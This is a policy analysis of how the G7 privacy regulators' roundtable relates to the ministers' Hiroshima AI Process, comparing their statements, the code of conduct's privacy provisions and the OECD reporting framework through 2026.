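# The G7 privacy regulators' roundtable and the Hiroshima AI Process

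## The regulators' roundtable, the ministers' meetings and the Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 consists of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The leaders first met in France in 1975 to discuss economic and geopolitical issues (Dufresne, 2025, *Opening remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). Each year, one country holds the presidency and hosts the leaders' summit and a series of smaller meetings. Two of the smaller groups deal with data and artificial intelligence. One is made up of the ministers responsible for digital and technology policy. The other is the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable, where the regulators that enforce privacy law have met every year since 2021.

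In 2023, under Japan's presidency, both groups took up generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The regulators issued a Statement on Generative AI in June. The ministers ran the Hiroshima AI Process, which led by the end of the year to a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Both groups were also working on Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), a policy aim Japan proposed in 2019 to let data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Whether the regulators' work shaped what the ministers wrote depends partly on who these bodies are and when they met.

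### Members and powers

The roundtable has nine member regulators, according to *G7-Roundtable*, a page published by the German regulator, BfDI. Seven are national regulators and two are EU bodies: the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The chair passes each year to the regulator of the country that holds the G7 presidency.

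| Member | Regulator | Year and place as chair |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 2021, online |
| Germany | Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) | 2022, Bonn |
| Japan | Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) | 2023, Tokyo |
| Italy | Garante per la protezione dei dati personali | 2024, Rome |
| Canada | Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC) | 2025, Chelsea, Quebec |
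| France | Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) | 2026, Paris |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 2027, planned |
| European Union | European Data Protection Board; European Data Protection Supervisor | none |

The American member, the FTC, is slightly unusual because it is a consumer protection and competition agency that also polices privacy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Membership and outcomes* lists a second American attendee, the Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties, but the German and French lists do not.

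These regulators enforce binding law at home. Compliance Week, a trade publication, reported in May 2025 that the FTC had ordered the web hosting company GoDaddy to set up a "robust" security programme after at least three data breaches. It also reported a French fine of about $829,000 for failures to safeguard user data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The roundtable has no enforcement power, and the communiqués, joint statements and yearly action plans it produces are not binding. CNIL (2026), announcing the Paris meeting in *G7 2026*, gave the group three aims: to exchange information, to let the heads of the authorities discuss strategy, and to seek common positions "as far as possible".

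The ministers' declarations do not bind anyone either, but they carry a different weight because ministers speak for governments. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings*, a list kept at the University of Toronto, goes back to a 2016 meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, when the group was called the ICT ministers. The title has changed often since then, and the ministers' portfolios vary by country. At the 2026 meeting, the minister for digital transformation represented Germany and the minister of enterprises represented Italy. The G7 leaders can instruct the ministers and then endorse or welcome the result.

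A company would not break any law by ignoring the Hiroshima code, but a member of the roundtable could investigate it for mishandling personal data while training a model, whatever the code contained. Although the regulators have the stronger powers over individual companies, they have no formal power over the wording of a G7 declaration and can only try to persuade.

### How close the roundtable has been to the ministers' track

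The roundtable began as an offshoot of the ministers' work on data flows. On 28 April 2021 the ministers announced a roadmap for cooperation on data free flow with trust (DFFT). The regulators first met on 7 and 8 September that year, chaired by the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. The meeting's communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2021), places it "in the context of" the roadmap. Besides data transfers, the regulators discussed online tracking, competition, the pandemic, government access to personal data and AI. They agreed to argue for a "central role" for themselves in the future governance of AI. The Hiroshima Process, an obvious forum for that argument, began two years later.

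The regulators' roundtable was most closely linked to the digital ministers' work in September 2022, when it met in Bonn. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Data Free Flow with Trust and knowledge sharing* (2022), the regulators placed their talks "within the framework of the Digital Ministers' G7 Digital Track", which Germany ran that year as G7 president. They also made the roundtable permanent, with commissioners meeting annually and experts staying in contact between meetings. They urged governments to consult them early and regularly when international bodies were discussing data, and asked that dialogue between policymakers and regulators become an integral part of the G7's digital work.

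No later communiqué repeats the Bonn formula. In Tokyo in 2023, the regulators described a meeting led by the PPC's chairperson, Tanno Mieko, and welcomed the ministers' latest declaration. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2024) did much the same in Rome in their *Communiqué*, "Privacy in the age of data". A year later, in Canada, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) wrote to "offer our support" to the leaders and ministers where their expertise could help, wording that treats the regulators as a separate body. CNIL presented the 2026 meeting as part of the French G7 presidency and did not mention the ministers' track.

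From 2023 onwards, the regulators' public texts describe no formal role for the roundtable in the ministers' track, but officials can talk without a communiqué mentioning it, and the two groups have stayed in contact. CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026) recounts that in Paris in June 2026, Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital technology and AI, briefed the regulators on the results of the ministers' meeting and the leaders' summit. In that briefing, the governments informed the regulators after the texts from both meetings were final. The two groups' meetings had also overlapped in December 2025, when the ministers met in Montreal on the 8th and 9th and the regulators met online on the 9th and 10th.

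### The three working groups

Three working groups do most of the roundtable's work between its yearly meetings. In 2022 it had two, one on technologies and one on enforcement. The PPC then proposed organising the work around three pillars, and by the Tokyo meeting each pillar had its own group.

The DFFT group compares transfer tools, the legal mechanisms for sending personal data abroad, such as model contract clauses and certification schemes. It looks for common ground between them to make it easier for companies to work under several countries' rules. The ICO and CNIL led the group in 2023. By May 2026, according to CNIL's *Overview* (2026), the Japanese and German regulators chaired it.

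The emerging technologies group handles AI. Canada's regulator chaired it in 2023 and the ICO chairs it now. The group has produced a case study on synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records, and a paper comparing how G7 countries define anonymisation and related terms. In June 2023 it also committed to working on protecting personal data in generative AI.

The FTC and the PPC have led the enforcement group throughout. The group has produced a standard form that one regulator can use to request information from another, a list of contacts and, more recently, a PPC repository of public enforcement cases. The ministers have no equivalent work because they do not run investigations.

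### Japan's presidency in 2023

Different Japanese bodies ran the two tracks. The PPC chaired the regulators' roundtable. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) hosted the ministers' Hiroshima talks, a one-hour online meeting on 7 September. The Digital Agency seems to have carried the government's side of the DFFT work, although neither the regulators' June communiqué nor the communications ministry's account of the September talks mentions the agency. The agency does belong to the ministers' track. Its *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) records that its vice-minister, Tomiyasu, and a state minister from the communications ministry attended the 2026 meeting in Paris.

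Chairing the roundtable did not give the PPC a seat at the ministers' meetings, so the regulators could influence the Hiroshima texts only through another Japanese body, the other six governments or the EU.

| Date in 2023 | Who met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Ministers, Takasaki | Declaration supporting DFFT and closer cooperation among the regulators |
| 20 May | Leaders, Hiroshima | Communiqué instructing ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process |
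| 20–21 June | Regulators, Tokyo | Communiqué, action plan and Statement on Generative AI |
| 7 September | Ministers, online | Statement with a basic outline of rules for AI developers |
| 30 October | Leaders, joint statement | Welcome for the principles and code for developers |
| 1 December | Ministers, online | Endorsement of the complete policy framework |

The regulators addressed data flows after the ministers and leaders had already acted. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023), they responded to a declaration that the ministers had finished in April, with an annex on DFFT that the leaders had endorsed in May. They addressed AI at an earlier stage, meeting in Tokyo when the Hiroshima Process was one month old. Their statement on AI came out eleven weeks before the ministers' first outline and just over four months before the principles and code. The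 ministers therefore had time to use the statement, but the timing does not prove that it influenced them.

In May, the leaders asked for a G7 working group that would cooperate with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international initiative on AI policy. Their instructions did not steer the ministers towards the privacy regulators. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) reprints the suggested topics, which were governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Privacy was not on the list, but the topics were only examples, so ministers were free to add it. "Governance" or "responsible use" could also have been read broadly enough to include it.

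### What the Hiroshima Process produced

The finished package is called the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework and has four parts. An OECD report came first and gave the ministers a shared account of the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The guiding principles followed in two stages: eleven in October for organisations developing advanced AI, and twelve in December for all AI actors, including those who deploy and use the systems. The code of conduct was issued alongside the October principles and turns those eleven into actions for developers. The last part is cooperation on projects, such as research into ways of identifying AI-generated disinformation.

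In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued on 30 October, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to finish the framework by the end of the year. They also asked for consultation with governments, academia, civil society and the private sector. The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December, according to CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. In February 2025, the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework through which organisations can describe how they apply the code, which is also voluntary.

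### Both bodies in late 2026

Both groups met in Paris in 2026, about four weeks apart. On 29 May the ministers adopted a declaration in which they commended a revision of the reporting framework and welcomed the Hiroshima Process's action plan for 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The plan came from the Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporters of the process that started in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. The group's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026* (2026), dated 16 March, puts its membership at 66. The regulators met on 25 and 26 June. Much of their agenda concerned children's privacy, including a statement on age checks and a paper on connected home devices, but they also discussed AI agents that act with little human intervention. In the G7 Data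 Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026), they welcomed the ministers' commitments on age checks and DFFT.

The ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss the security of the most capable AI models. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the Friends Group had by then grown to 70 members and that 31 organisations had submitted reports under the revised framework, compared with 19 in the first round. The French chair's statement raised the option of a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on these models, and listed four existing G7 channels to build on: the digital and technology working group, two cybersecurity groups and a group of cyber experts from the financial authorities. The regulators' roundtable was not listed, which is unsurprising because the subject was cyberattacks, loss of control and help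 with chemical or biological weapons rather than personal data. The privacy regulators will next meet in the United States in 2027, with the FTC as chair.

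## What the regulators' and ministers' texts on AI say about each other

The regulators cited the G7 governments on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and on age checks for children in 2026. In the same period, the digital ministers cited the regulators on AI once, in one sentence of a statement dated 1 December 2023. The regulators have argued since 2021 that they should have a role in governing AI, but the ministers have not directly responded in their main declarations and statements from 2023 onwards.

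### How the regulators have quoted governments

In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023), the regulators welcomed the declaration that G7 ministers had adopted in Takasaki about seven weeks earlier, in April 2023. They repeated, almost word for word, its position that AI rules "should be human centric and based on democratic values", including the protection of privacy and personal data. They did not quote the ministers' next sentence, which called for rules that keep "an open and enabling environment" for AI development. The regulators added that existing law already applies to generative AI. They ended by committing to contribute to discussions "in other international fora", without naming any.

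Three of the texts the regulators issued in Rome on 11 October 2024 quote the same sentence from the G7 ministers' declaration of March 2024, about the "evolving and complex challenges" that digital technologies pose for privacy. These are the communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024) and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024). The statement on trustworthy AI also quotes two passages on AI in the public sector and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for delivering services. It cuts all three quotations short. In the declaration, the first sentence goes on from personal data to security, intellectual property, the environment and digital divides. The other two passages both put intellectual property next to personal data,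 and the regulators left it out. They marked the cuts and did not distort the meaning, but anyone reading only the quotations would think the ministers had given privacy more prominence than they did.

In 2025 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities quoted the leaders instead. The regulators welcomed the leaders' statement *AI for Prosperity* and highlighted its commitments to adopt AI in public services "while respecting human rights and privacy" and to help small firms use AI that respects personal data and intellectual property.

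In 2026 the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities did not quote the governments on AI, though they welcomed the ministers' commitment to age checks that are, among other things, "rights-respecting, privacy-preserving and interoperable", and pointed readers to their own statement on age checks. The quoted phrase is not in the main text of the ministers' declaration of May 2026 and presumably comes from the separate principles on protecting minors that the ministers endorsed in it. Both groups also dealt with deepfakes and AI agents that year. The ministers took note of a French policy paper on agents led by Inria, the national computer science institute, but the regulators did not cite it when they discussed agents four weeks later.

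The regulators read the governments' texts closely and quote the lines that mention privacy, which lets them argue that governments have already accepted the principle. These quotations are weak evidence that the ministers changed the regulators' minds, since the regulators held these positions anyway.

### The ministers' welcome of December 2023

The ministers mentioned the regulators' texts only once, in their statement of 1 December 2023, in which they endorsed the complete Hiroshima framework. In a paragraph on other people's contributions, they acknowledged the OECD's report on generative AI for its "important role as input" to discussions on the principles and code, thanked the stakeholders who had taken part in consultations, and said they "also welcome" the regulators' Statement on Generative AI.

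The ministers credited the OECD with input and the stakeholders with taking part, but they did not credit the regulators with either. This suggests, though not decisively, that the regulators' statement was not a working document for the negotiators. The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 had also used the word "welcome" for the OECD report, which did feed into the principles. The sentence about the regulators is also in the paragraph on contributions, so the ministers may have considered the regulators' statement a contribution. The sentence does show that by 1 December the ministers knew about the regulators' statement and were willing to approve of it in public.

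The timing makes the welcome even less informative. The eleven principles for developers and the code were finished by 30 October 2023, when the G7 leaders welcomed them in a statement. In December the ministers added a twelfth principle, which asks everyone involved with AI to improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks, but does not deal with personal data. If the regulators' statement affected the wording on personal data, it must have done so before the end of October, and the ministers had not publicly mentioned the regulators' statement by then.

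The ministers' welcome did not give the regulators a role either. In the same statement, the ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring how companies apply the code, "in consultation with the OECD and other stakeholders". The term "stakeholders" could include the regulators, but it is broad enough to cover almost anyone.

### Whom the ministers named instead

The ministers discussed AI in at least six other texts between April 2023 and May 2026. Besides the declarations and the September 2023 statement already described, these include the joint statement from the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) and the G7 ministers' declaration of December 2025. The ministers did not mention the privacy regulators in connection with AI in the main text of any of the six. They mentioned the roundtable in April 2023 and March 2024, but only in connection with data flows.

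| Ministers' text | What they wrote about other bodies and AI |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | Planned to draw on the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI for talks on generative AI |
| 7 September 2023 | Welcomed the OECD's report; planned projects with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO |
| 15 March 2024 | Called on competition authorities to watch the AI industry; sought OECD support for monitoring the code |
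| 15 October 2024 | Welcomed a public-sector AI toolkit supported by the OECD and UNESCO; discussed the OECD's trial of the reporting framework |
| 9 December 2025 | Encouraged the OECD to help people understand companies' reports under the code |
| 29 May 2026 | Acknowledged the G7 Cyber Working Group's contribution to AI talks; welcomed a competition summit on AI inputs |

Competition authorities are the most useful comparison with the privacy regulators, because both enforce law against individual companies. In their March 2024 declaration, the ministers called on competition authorities to "prevent adverse effects at an early stage" in the AI industry and supported a competition summit in Rome with a particular focus on AI. They were evidently willing to give enforcement bodies a named part in their AI work, but they gave the privacy regulators no equivalent part, even though they warned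 in the same declaration about AI's risks to personal data.

The ministers gave even clearer credit in the 2026 declaration, where they wrote that the Cyber Working Group's outputs "informed the Digital and Technology Track's discussions on AI". They have not written anything similar about the roundtable in any of these texts.

The ministers' October 2024 statement does not mention the regulators, but it would be unfair to make much of this. The ministers met at Cernobbio only four days after the regulators published their case for a role in AI governance, and officials had probably settled most of the text by then. The two groups had an earlier opportunity for contact on 10 October 2024, when, according to a G7 ministerial summary of that date, the industry, technology and digital ministers met in Rome on the first day of the regulators' roundtable there. In their communiqué, the G7 Data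 Protection and Privacy Authorities thanked five outside organisations, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, for contributing to a session on trustworthy AI, but did not mention a minister taking part. By December 2025, the ministers had had more than a year to respond and still did not mention the regulators.

### The regulators' silence on the Hiroshima AI Process

The regulators have likewise not named the Hiroshima AI Process, the ministers' main AI project, in the main text of their 2023 statement on generative AI, their 2024 statement on trustworthy AI or any of their communiqués from 2023 to 2026.

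This was understandable in June 2023, as the process had produced nothing yet. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities did know about the summit that launched it, since their communiqué that month cited the Hiroshima leaders' communiqué on data flows.

The omission is harder to explain in October 2024, when the principles and code were almost a year old. In the Rome statement, the regulators set out to show that governments everywhere recognised privacy as part of trustworthy AI. They cited the OECD's 2019 recommendation, the G20's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul AI summits. They also cited three legal instruments: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the EU AI Act and the US president's executive order on AI.

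The regulators may have left out the Hiroshima principles partly because of how they arranged their list. They introduced most of the texts as support from "other international fora", so a G7 product did not belong there, and a voluntary code did not belong among the legal instruments. But they cited the ministers' 2023 and 2024 declarations in a separate paragraph for G7 texts. The Hiroshima principles would have fitted easily there and supported the regulators' argument, since the eleventh principle is that developers should protect personal data.

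The omission has several possible explanations. The regulators may have thought that the March 2024 declaration, in which ministers recommitted themselves to the Hiroshima framework, covered the point. They may have preferred not to draw attention to a voluntary code when their message was that companies must obey existing law. Or perhaps nobody thought of it. A group that had helped to write the eleventh principle would have had a good reason to mention it, so the omission is modest evidence that the regulators were not closely involved in writing it.

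### The regulators' case for a place in AI governance

In 2021, before generative AI became a subject at G7 summits, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities claimed a "leading role in the governance of AI, which is built on data". They wanted "red lines" for AI systems incompatible with fundamental rights, and enough staff and money for this role.

The regulators developed the argument in Rome three years later. They wrote that personal data are at the core of AI development, so they already supervise part of what developers do. They cited their experience of investigating AI providers, advising on legislation and running regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. Because they can examine both how developers build a system and how organisations use it, they said, they can catch problems before the system spreads. They already apply principles that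 appear in AI governance frameworks, such as fairness and transparency, and they argued that their independence makes their decisions impartial. They also compared their role to privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a product from the start, and wrote that the authorities too, "by design, must be included in the governance" of AI.

The best support for the argument from experience comes from Italy. In 2023 its regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante's vice president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, described the outcome in Tokyo the day after that year's roundtable, at an event co-hosted by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. According to the think tank's account, *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023), OpenAI published a notice explaining how it used personal data in training and gave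 users a way to refuse, and the Garante suspended the order. The regulator had thus changed a leading AI company's practices months before the G7 had a code of conduct.

The argument from personal data is more limited, because many of the Hiroshima principles concern matters such as cybersecurity, watermarking and research priorities, where a privacy regulator has no special claim to lead. A regulator's independence is also only partly a reason to involve it, because a regulator that helped ministers write a voluntary code might later have to investigate a company that had followed it.

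The regulators seem to have moderated their claim. They claimed a "leading role" in 2021, but in 2024 they demanded inclusion and a place "at the forefront" of cooperation with competition, communications and consumer protection authorities. Cerrina Feroni said in January 2025 that monitoring AI governance frameworks across the member countries was also a key objective of their work, according to Privacy Daily's *Global Privacy Harmonization Challenging Italian Data Protection Official Says* (2025).

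The governments did not reply in G7 texts, partly because of what the regulators had asked for. In 2024 the regulators asked "policymakers and regulators" in general for resources and recognition. They did not publicly ask to join the Hiroshima talks. Much of what they wanted was for national parliaments and governments to grant, as these were deciding who would enforce new AI laws.

Domestic plans for supervising AI varied. At the Tokyo event Bertrand du Marais, a commissioner at CNIL, said that French law had made his authority the supervisor for AI at the 2024 Olympics. The EU's proposed AI Act had the European Data Protection Supervisor oversee the EU's institutions. Canada's bill assigned enforcement to a ministry. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that privacy authorities "need to be front and center" in the future of AI governance. The Future of Privacy Forum reported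 discussion of all these plans but no mention of the Hiroshima Process, although seven of the roundtable's commissioners and senior officials spoke. The account was edited, so someone may have raised the subject without the organisers recording it.

### The Hiroshima working group

If the privacy regulators were directly involved, it was probably through the working group that prepared the ministers' texts. The G7 leaders asked for the group to operate "in an inclusive manner", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from the May 2023 summit. The ministers' September and December statements do not list the group's members. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described the attendees of the September ministerial meeting only as G7 countries and regions and related international organisations.

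None of the public texts described here puts a privacy regulator in the working group, but a regulator's official could still have joined a national delegation or commented on a draft that a ministry circulated in its own country. The regulators' ideas could also have reached the group through the OECD, whose summer 2023 report identified privacy and personal data protection as a key concern across the G7. That concern was common well beyond the roundtable, so its presence in the report does not show where it came from.

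Drafts of the principles and code from the summer and autumn of 2023 would be much better evidence, especially alongside comments from the regulators or a delegation's request to add wording from the regulators' statement. The G7 may never have published such papers, but readers can still compare the published principles and code with what the regulators asked for in June.

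## Personal data in the Hiroshima principles and code, compared with what the regulators asked for

When the G7 governments planned their talks on generative AI in spring 2023, they did not list privacy among the topics. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven principles for developers, the last of which covered personal data. The published drafts show roughly when the subject was added, but not who added it.

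### How personal data entered the principles

The G7 ministers drew up the list of topics, which included copyright, in Takasaki in April, and the leaders reused it almost unchanged in May. The ministers' declaration had the line on privacy that the regulators later quoted, and the G7 (2023) leaders included personal data protection among the values that should guide the governance of new technology. But neither group singled out privacy as a problem for the talks on generative AI.

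On 21 June, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities named eight areas of concern in their Statement on Generative AI. These ranged from the legal authority for using personal data to the responsibilities of companies that build on each other's models. One concern was model inversion, an attack that recovers personal information from a trained model. The regulators also wanted developers to practise privacy by design and to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a product could affect people's privacy.

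In July and August the OECD compiled *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* from a questionnaire to G7 members, with input from the Hiroshima working group. The report describes the results as "a snapshot in time" of trends in the first half of 2023. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, later told parliamentarians that its ranking of risks put disinformation first, copyright second and privacy third, followed by bias and discrimination. He did not say how many members had chosen each risk, and with so few respondents, one or two answers could have separated second place from third.

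The G7 ministers published ten draft principles on 7 September. None dealt with personal data, although the fifth mentioned privacy policies as part of risk management. Just before the list, the ministers promised to "continue to consider" copyright and data protection "as part of these principles". The final text keeps the ten drafts in the same order, with some rewording, and adds an eleventh principle on both subjects, which calls for "appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". The negotiators therefore settled principle 11 in the 53 days before the leaders welcomed the principles on 30 October.

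### The regulators' concerns and the code

Action 11 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* corresponds to principle 11. In it, the G7 governments encouraged developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to adopt safeguards for privacy and intellectual property. They suggested privacy-preserving training techniques, and testing to make sure that systems do not reveal confidential or sensitive data.

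Privacy also comes up in four other actions. Developers should look for the risk that a system will break privacy law (Action 1), discuss threats to personal data in public reports (Action 3), disclose privacy policies that cover user prompts and outputs (Action 5) and give priority to research on privacy, among other subjects (Action 8).

| What the regulators raised in June 2023 | Closest provision in the code | Result |
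|---|---|---|
| Legal authority for processing personal data | Action 11: comply with applicable law; Action 1: consider the risk of breaking privacy law | Partly matched |
| Attacks that extract training data | Action 11: test that systems do not reveal sensitive data; Action 6: secure models and datasets | Matched |
| Accurate, complete and current personal information in outputs | Action 11: manage data quality, but to reduce bias | Partly matched |
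| Transparency, especially in decisions about individuals | Actions 3 and 5: public reports and privacy policies | Partly matched |
| Technical documentation for checking compliance | Action 1: document testing and risk measures, including for privacy law | Matched |
| Access, correction, erasure and refusal of automated decisions | Action 11: respect "rights related to privacy", with no right named | Absent |
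| Responsibility along the supply chain | Action 3: inform deployers; Action 5: accountability within the organisation | Partly matched |
| Data minimisation: collecting only what a task requires | None | Absent |
| Privacy by design and privacy impact assessments | Action 1: assess risks before release; Action 11: privacy-preserving training | Partly matched |
| Particular care over children's data | Action 8: research on protecting children | Partly matched |

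The principles and code most closely match what the regulators asked for on security and documentation, which a safety engineer would want even without privacy concerns. The two gaps concern matters specific to data protection law. One of these, data minimisation, is also awkward for developers of general-purpose models, because it limits collection to what a specified task needs and these models have no single task. Governments may have left it out for that reason, or because they thought existing law covered it.

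The wording of Action 11 is also weaker than the regulators'. The regulators wrote that developers "must comply with the existing laws", while under the code they "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks". The governments only "encouraged" developers to put privacy safeguards in place, although they used "commit" elsewhere in the code, for example on the risks that developers should test for.

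The code's call to comply with the law covers the items on the regulators' list only where the law already requires them, so it gives people no new protections. For example, Action 11 does not give a right to erasure to people whose country has none. The code also leaves out cross-border transfers of personal data, which the G7 handled separately under DFFT.

### An example: a false statement about a person

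Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot about herself and it replies that she has a conviction for fraud, though she has never been charged with anything. She asks the developer to correct the statement or erase her data.

Under the regulators' statement, the developer should already have had measures in place to keep personal information in its outputs accurate. It should also have a working way for the person concerned to see her data, have errors corrected and have the data erased. If another company runs the chatbot, the developer should have made sure that company could meet its own obligations. The statement is not binding, but the regulators were largely describing duties they already enforced.

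Under the code, she could report the error, because Action 2 encourages developers to let users report problems after release. Under Action 3, the developer would also publish the system's limitations, which might include a tendency to invent facts. But no action specifically requires the developer to reply to her, correct the output or delete anything. The developer could ignore her letter and still say it followed the code, unless it counts her complaint as a breach of applicable law.

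Binding law gives her much more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets her ask for correction or, on certain grounds, erasure. The developer normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. If it refuses, she can complain to CNIL, which can order changes and impose fines. The United States had no general federal equivalent when the G7 issued the code, so an American in her position would have depended largely on state law.

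Even when a person has these rights, a developer may find it hard to provide a remedy. A language model does not usually store a record about the person that an employee can edit. The developer could block certain answers about them, remove documents from the data for its next model, or retrain the current one at considerable cost. Blocking answers hides a false statement from users but may leave the model unchanged. The regulators wanted developers to prepare "technical and organizational measures" for requests under these rights, which makes sense because a developer that waits for the first complaint may have no good option left.

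### Whether the regulators caused principle 11

The timing is the strongest argument that the regulators influenced the Hiroshima process. Privacy was not among the leaders' topics in May, but it was one of the OECD report's main concerns by the end of the summer, and the regulators published their statement in between. There is also some overlap in substance, especially on stopping models from revealing training data.

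The OECD questionnaire is a stronger candidate, because the ministers wrote in their September statement that the report's findings would "help inform our future work on advanced AI systems". The promise to consider data protection comes later in the same statement. A regulator may have helped its government answer the questionnaire, but a digital ministry would hardly have needed that help to name privacy as a risk.

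The ministers had endorsed privacy protection in AI policy in April, before the regulators met in Tokyo. They also built the code on the OECD AI Principles, which governments had agreed to in 2019 and which the regulators later cited in support of privacy. It is therefore difficult to credit the regulators with persuading governments to support privacy protection.

Two other possible sources explain less. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security, watermarking and public reporting. These closely resemble several of the ten draft principles but mention privacy only as a subject for research. They could account for the reference to privacy in Action 8, but not for principle 11. The European Commission consulted stakeholders on draft principles in October. The stakeholders' comments may have changed the wording, but the ministers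 had already listed data protection in September.

Negotiators could add a subject without help from the privacy regulators, as they did with copyright. The regulators did not mention copyright in June, but it appeared beside data protection in the September promise and again in principle 11. The comparison with privacy is imperfect because copyright had been on the leaders' list from the start, while somebody had to add privacy.

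The wording also suggests that the regulators had little influence on what the code says about personal data. If the negotiators had worked from the June statement, some of its characteristic terms would probably have survived, but the code does not contain "minimization", "rectification", "erasure" or "privacy by design". This is not proof, because diplomats could have removed such terms to satisfy a government with weaker privacy law. Still, principle 11 would probably have read much the same without the regulators' statement, although the regulators may have made privacy harder to leave out.

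### What companies report about privacy

The code had no reporting system at first. In 2024 the ministers' working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer, with a deadline of 6 September. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) had a separate section for Action 11, with five questions on data quality, leaks of sensitive data, privacy, intellectual property and compliance with the law in different countries.

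The version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* that opened in February 2025 has 39 questions in seven sections, and Action 11 no longer has its own section. One item combines the questions on privacy and leaks, and others cover data quality, privacy policies and the sources of training data. This version omits the pilot's question about complying with the law across countries, which was the closest to the regulators' concern with legal authority.

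Companies could answer in free text of any length. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer on protecting privacy only refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub and Privacy Center, and the answer on privacy policies refers to the same sites. Elsewhere, the report states that all staff receive privacy training when they join and every year afterwards. The linked pages may be detailed, but anyone comparing companies has to find and read them separately, and a company can change its website after it submits a report.

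Another respondent, an adviser who does not develop AI, did mention legal authority. The adviser's 2025 report, published through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, recommended that clients have a clear process for training data, "including legal basis pursuant GDPR". This is close to what the regulators asked for in June 2023, but it is advice to clients and does not show what any developer did.

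The OECD analysed reports from 20 organisations in September 2025. When it announced the results, the OECD (2025) emphasised that leading developers were making their systems "more robust and secure" and testing them with increasingly sophisticated methods. Its summary of the findings also noted that organisations differed widely in how they identified and evaluated risks. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed part of this variation to the unstructured form and noted that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they governed AI. Some of the good practice in the reports may therefore owe more to binding law than to the code.

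Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers or check whether they are true. An answer that only points to a privacy page can therefore pass. Brookings, an American think tank, reviewed the framework and called for stronger verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for.

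### The 2026 revision and the regulators' part in it

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to make reporting easier for smaller organisations. This version separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can concentrate on the questions that fit its role (OECD, 2026). The form combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. According to the guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), 57 organisations had promised at launch to use it. Between the launch and 19 November, the OECD published 35 reports. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had promised a report but was not yet listed.

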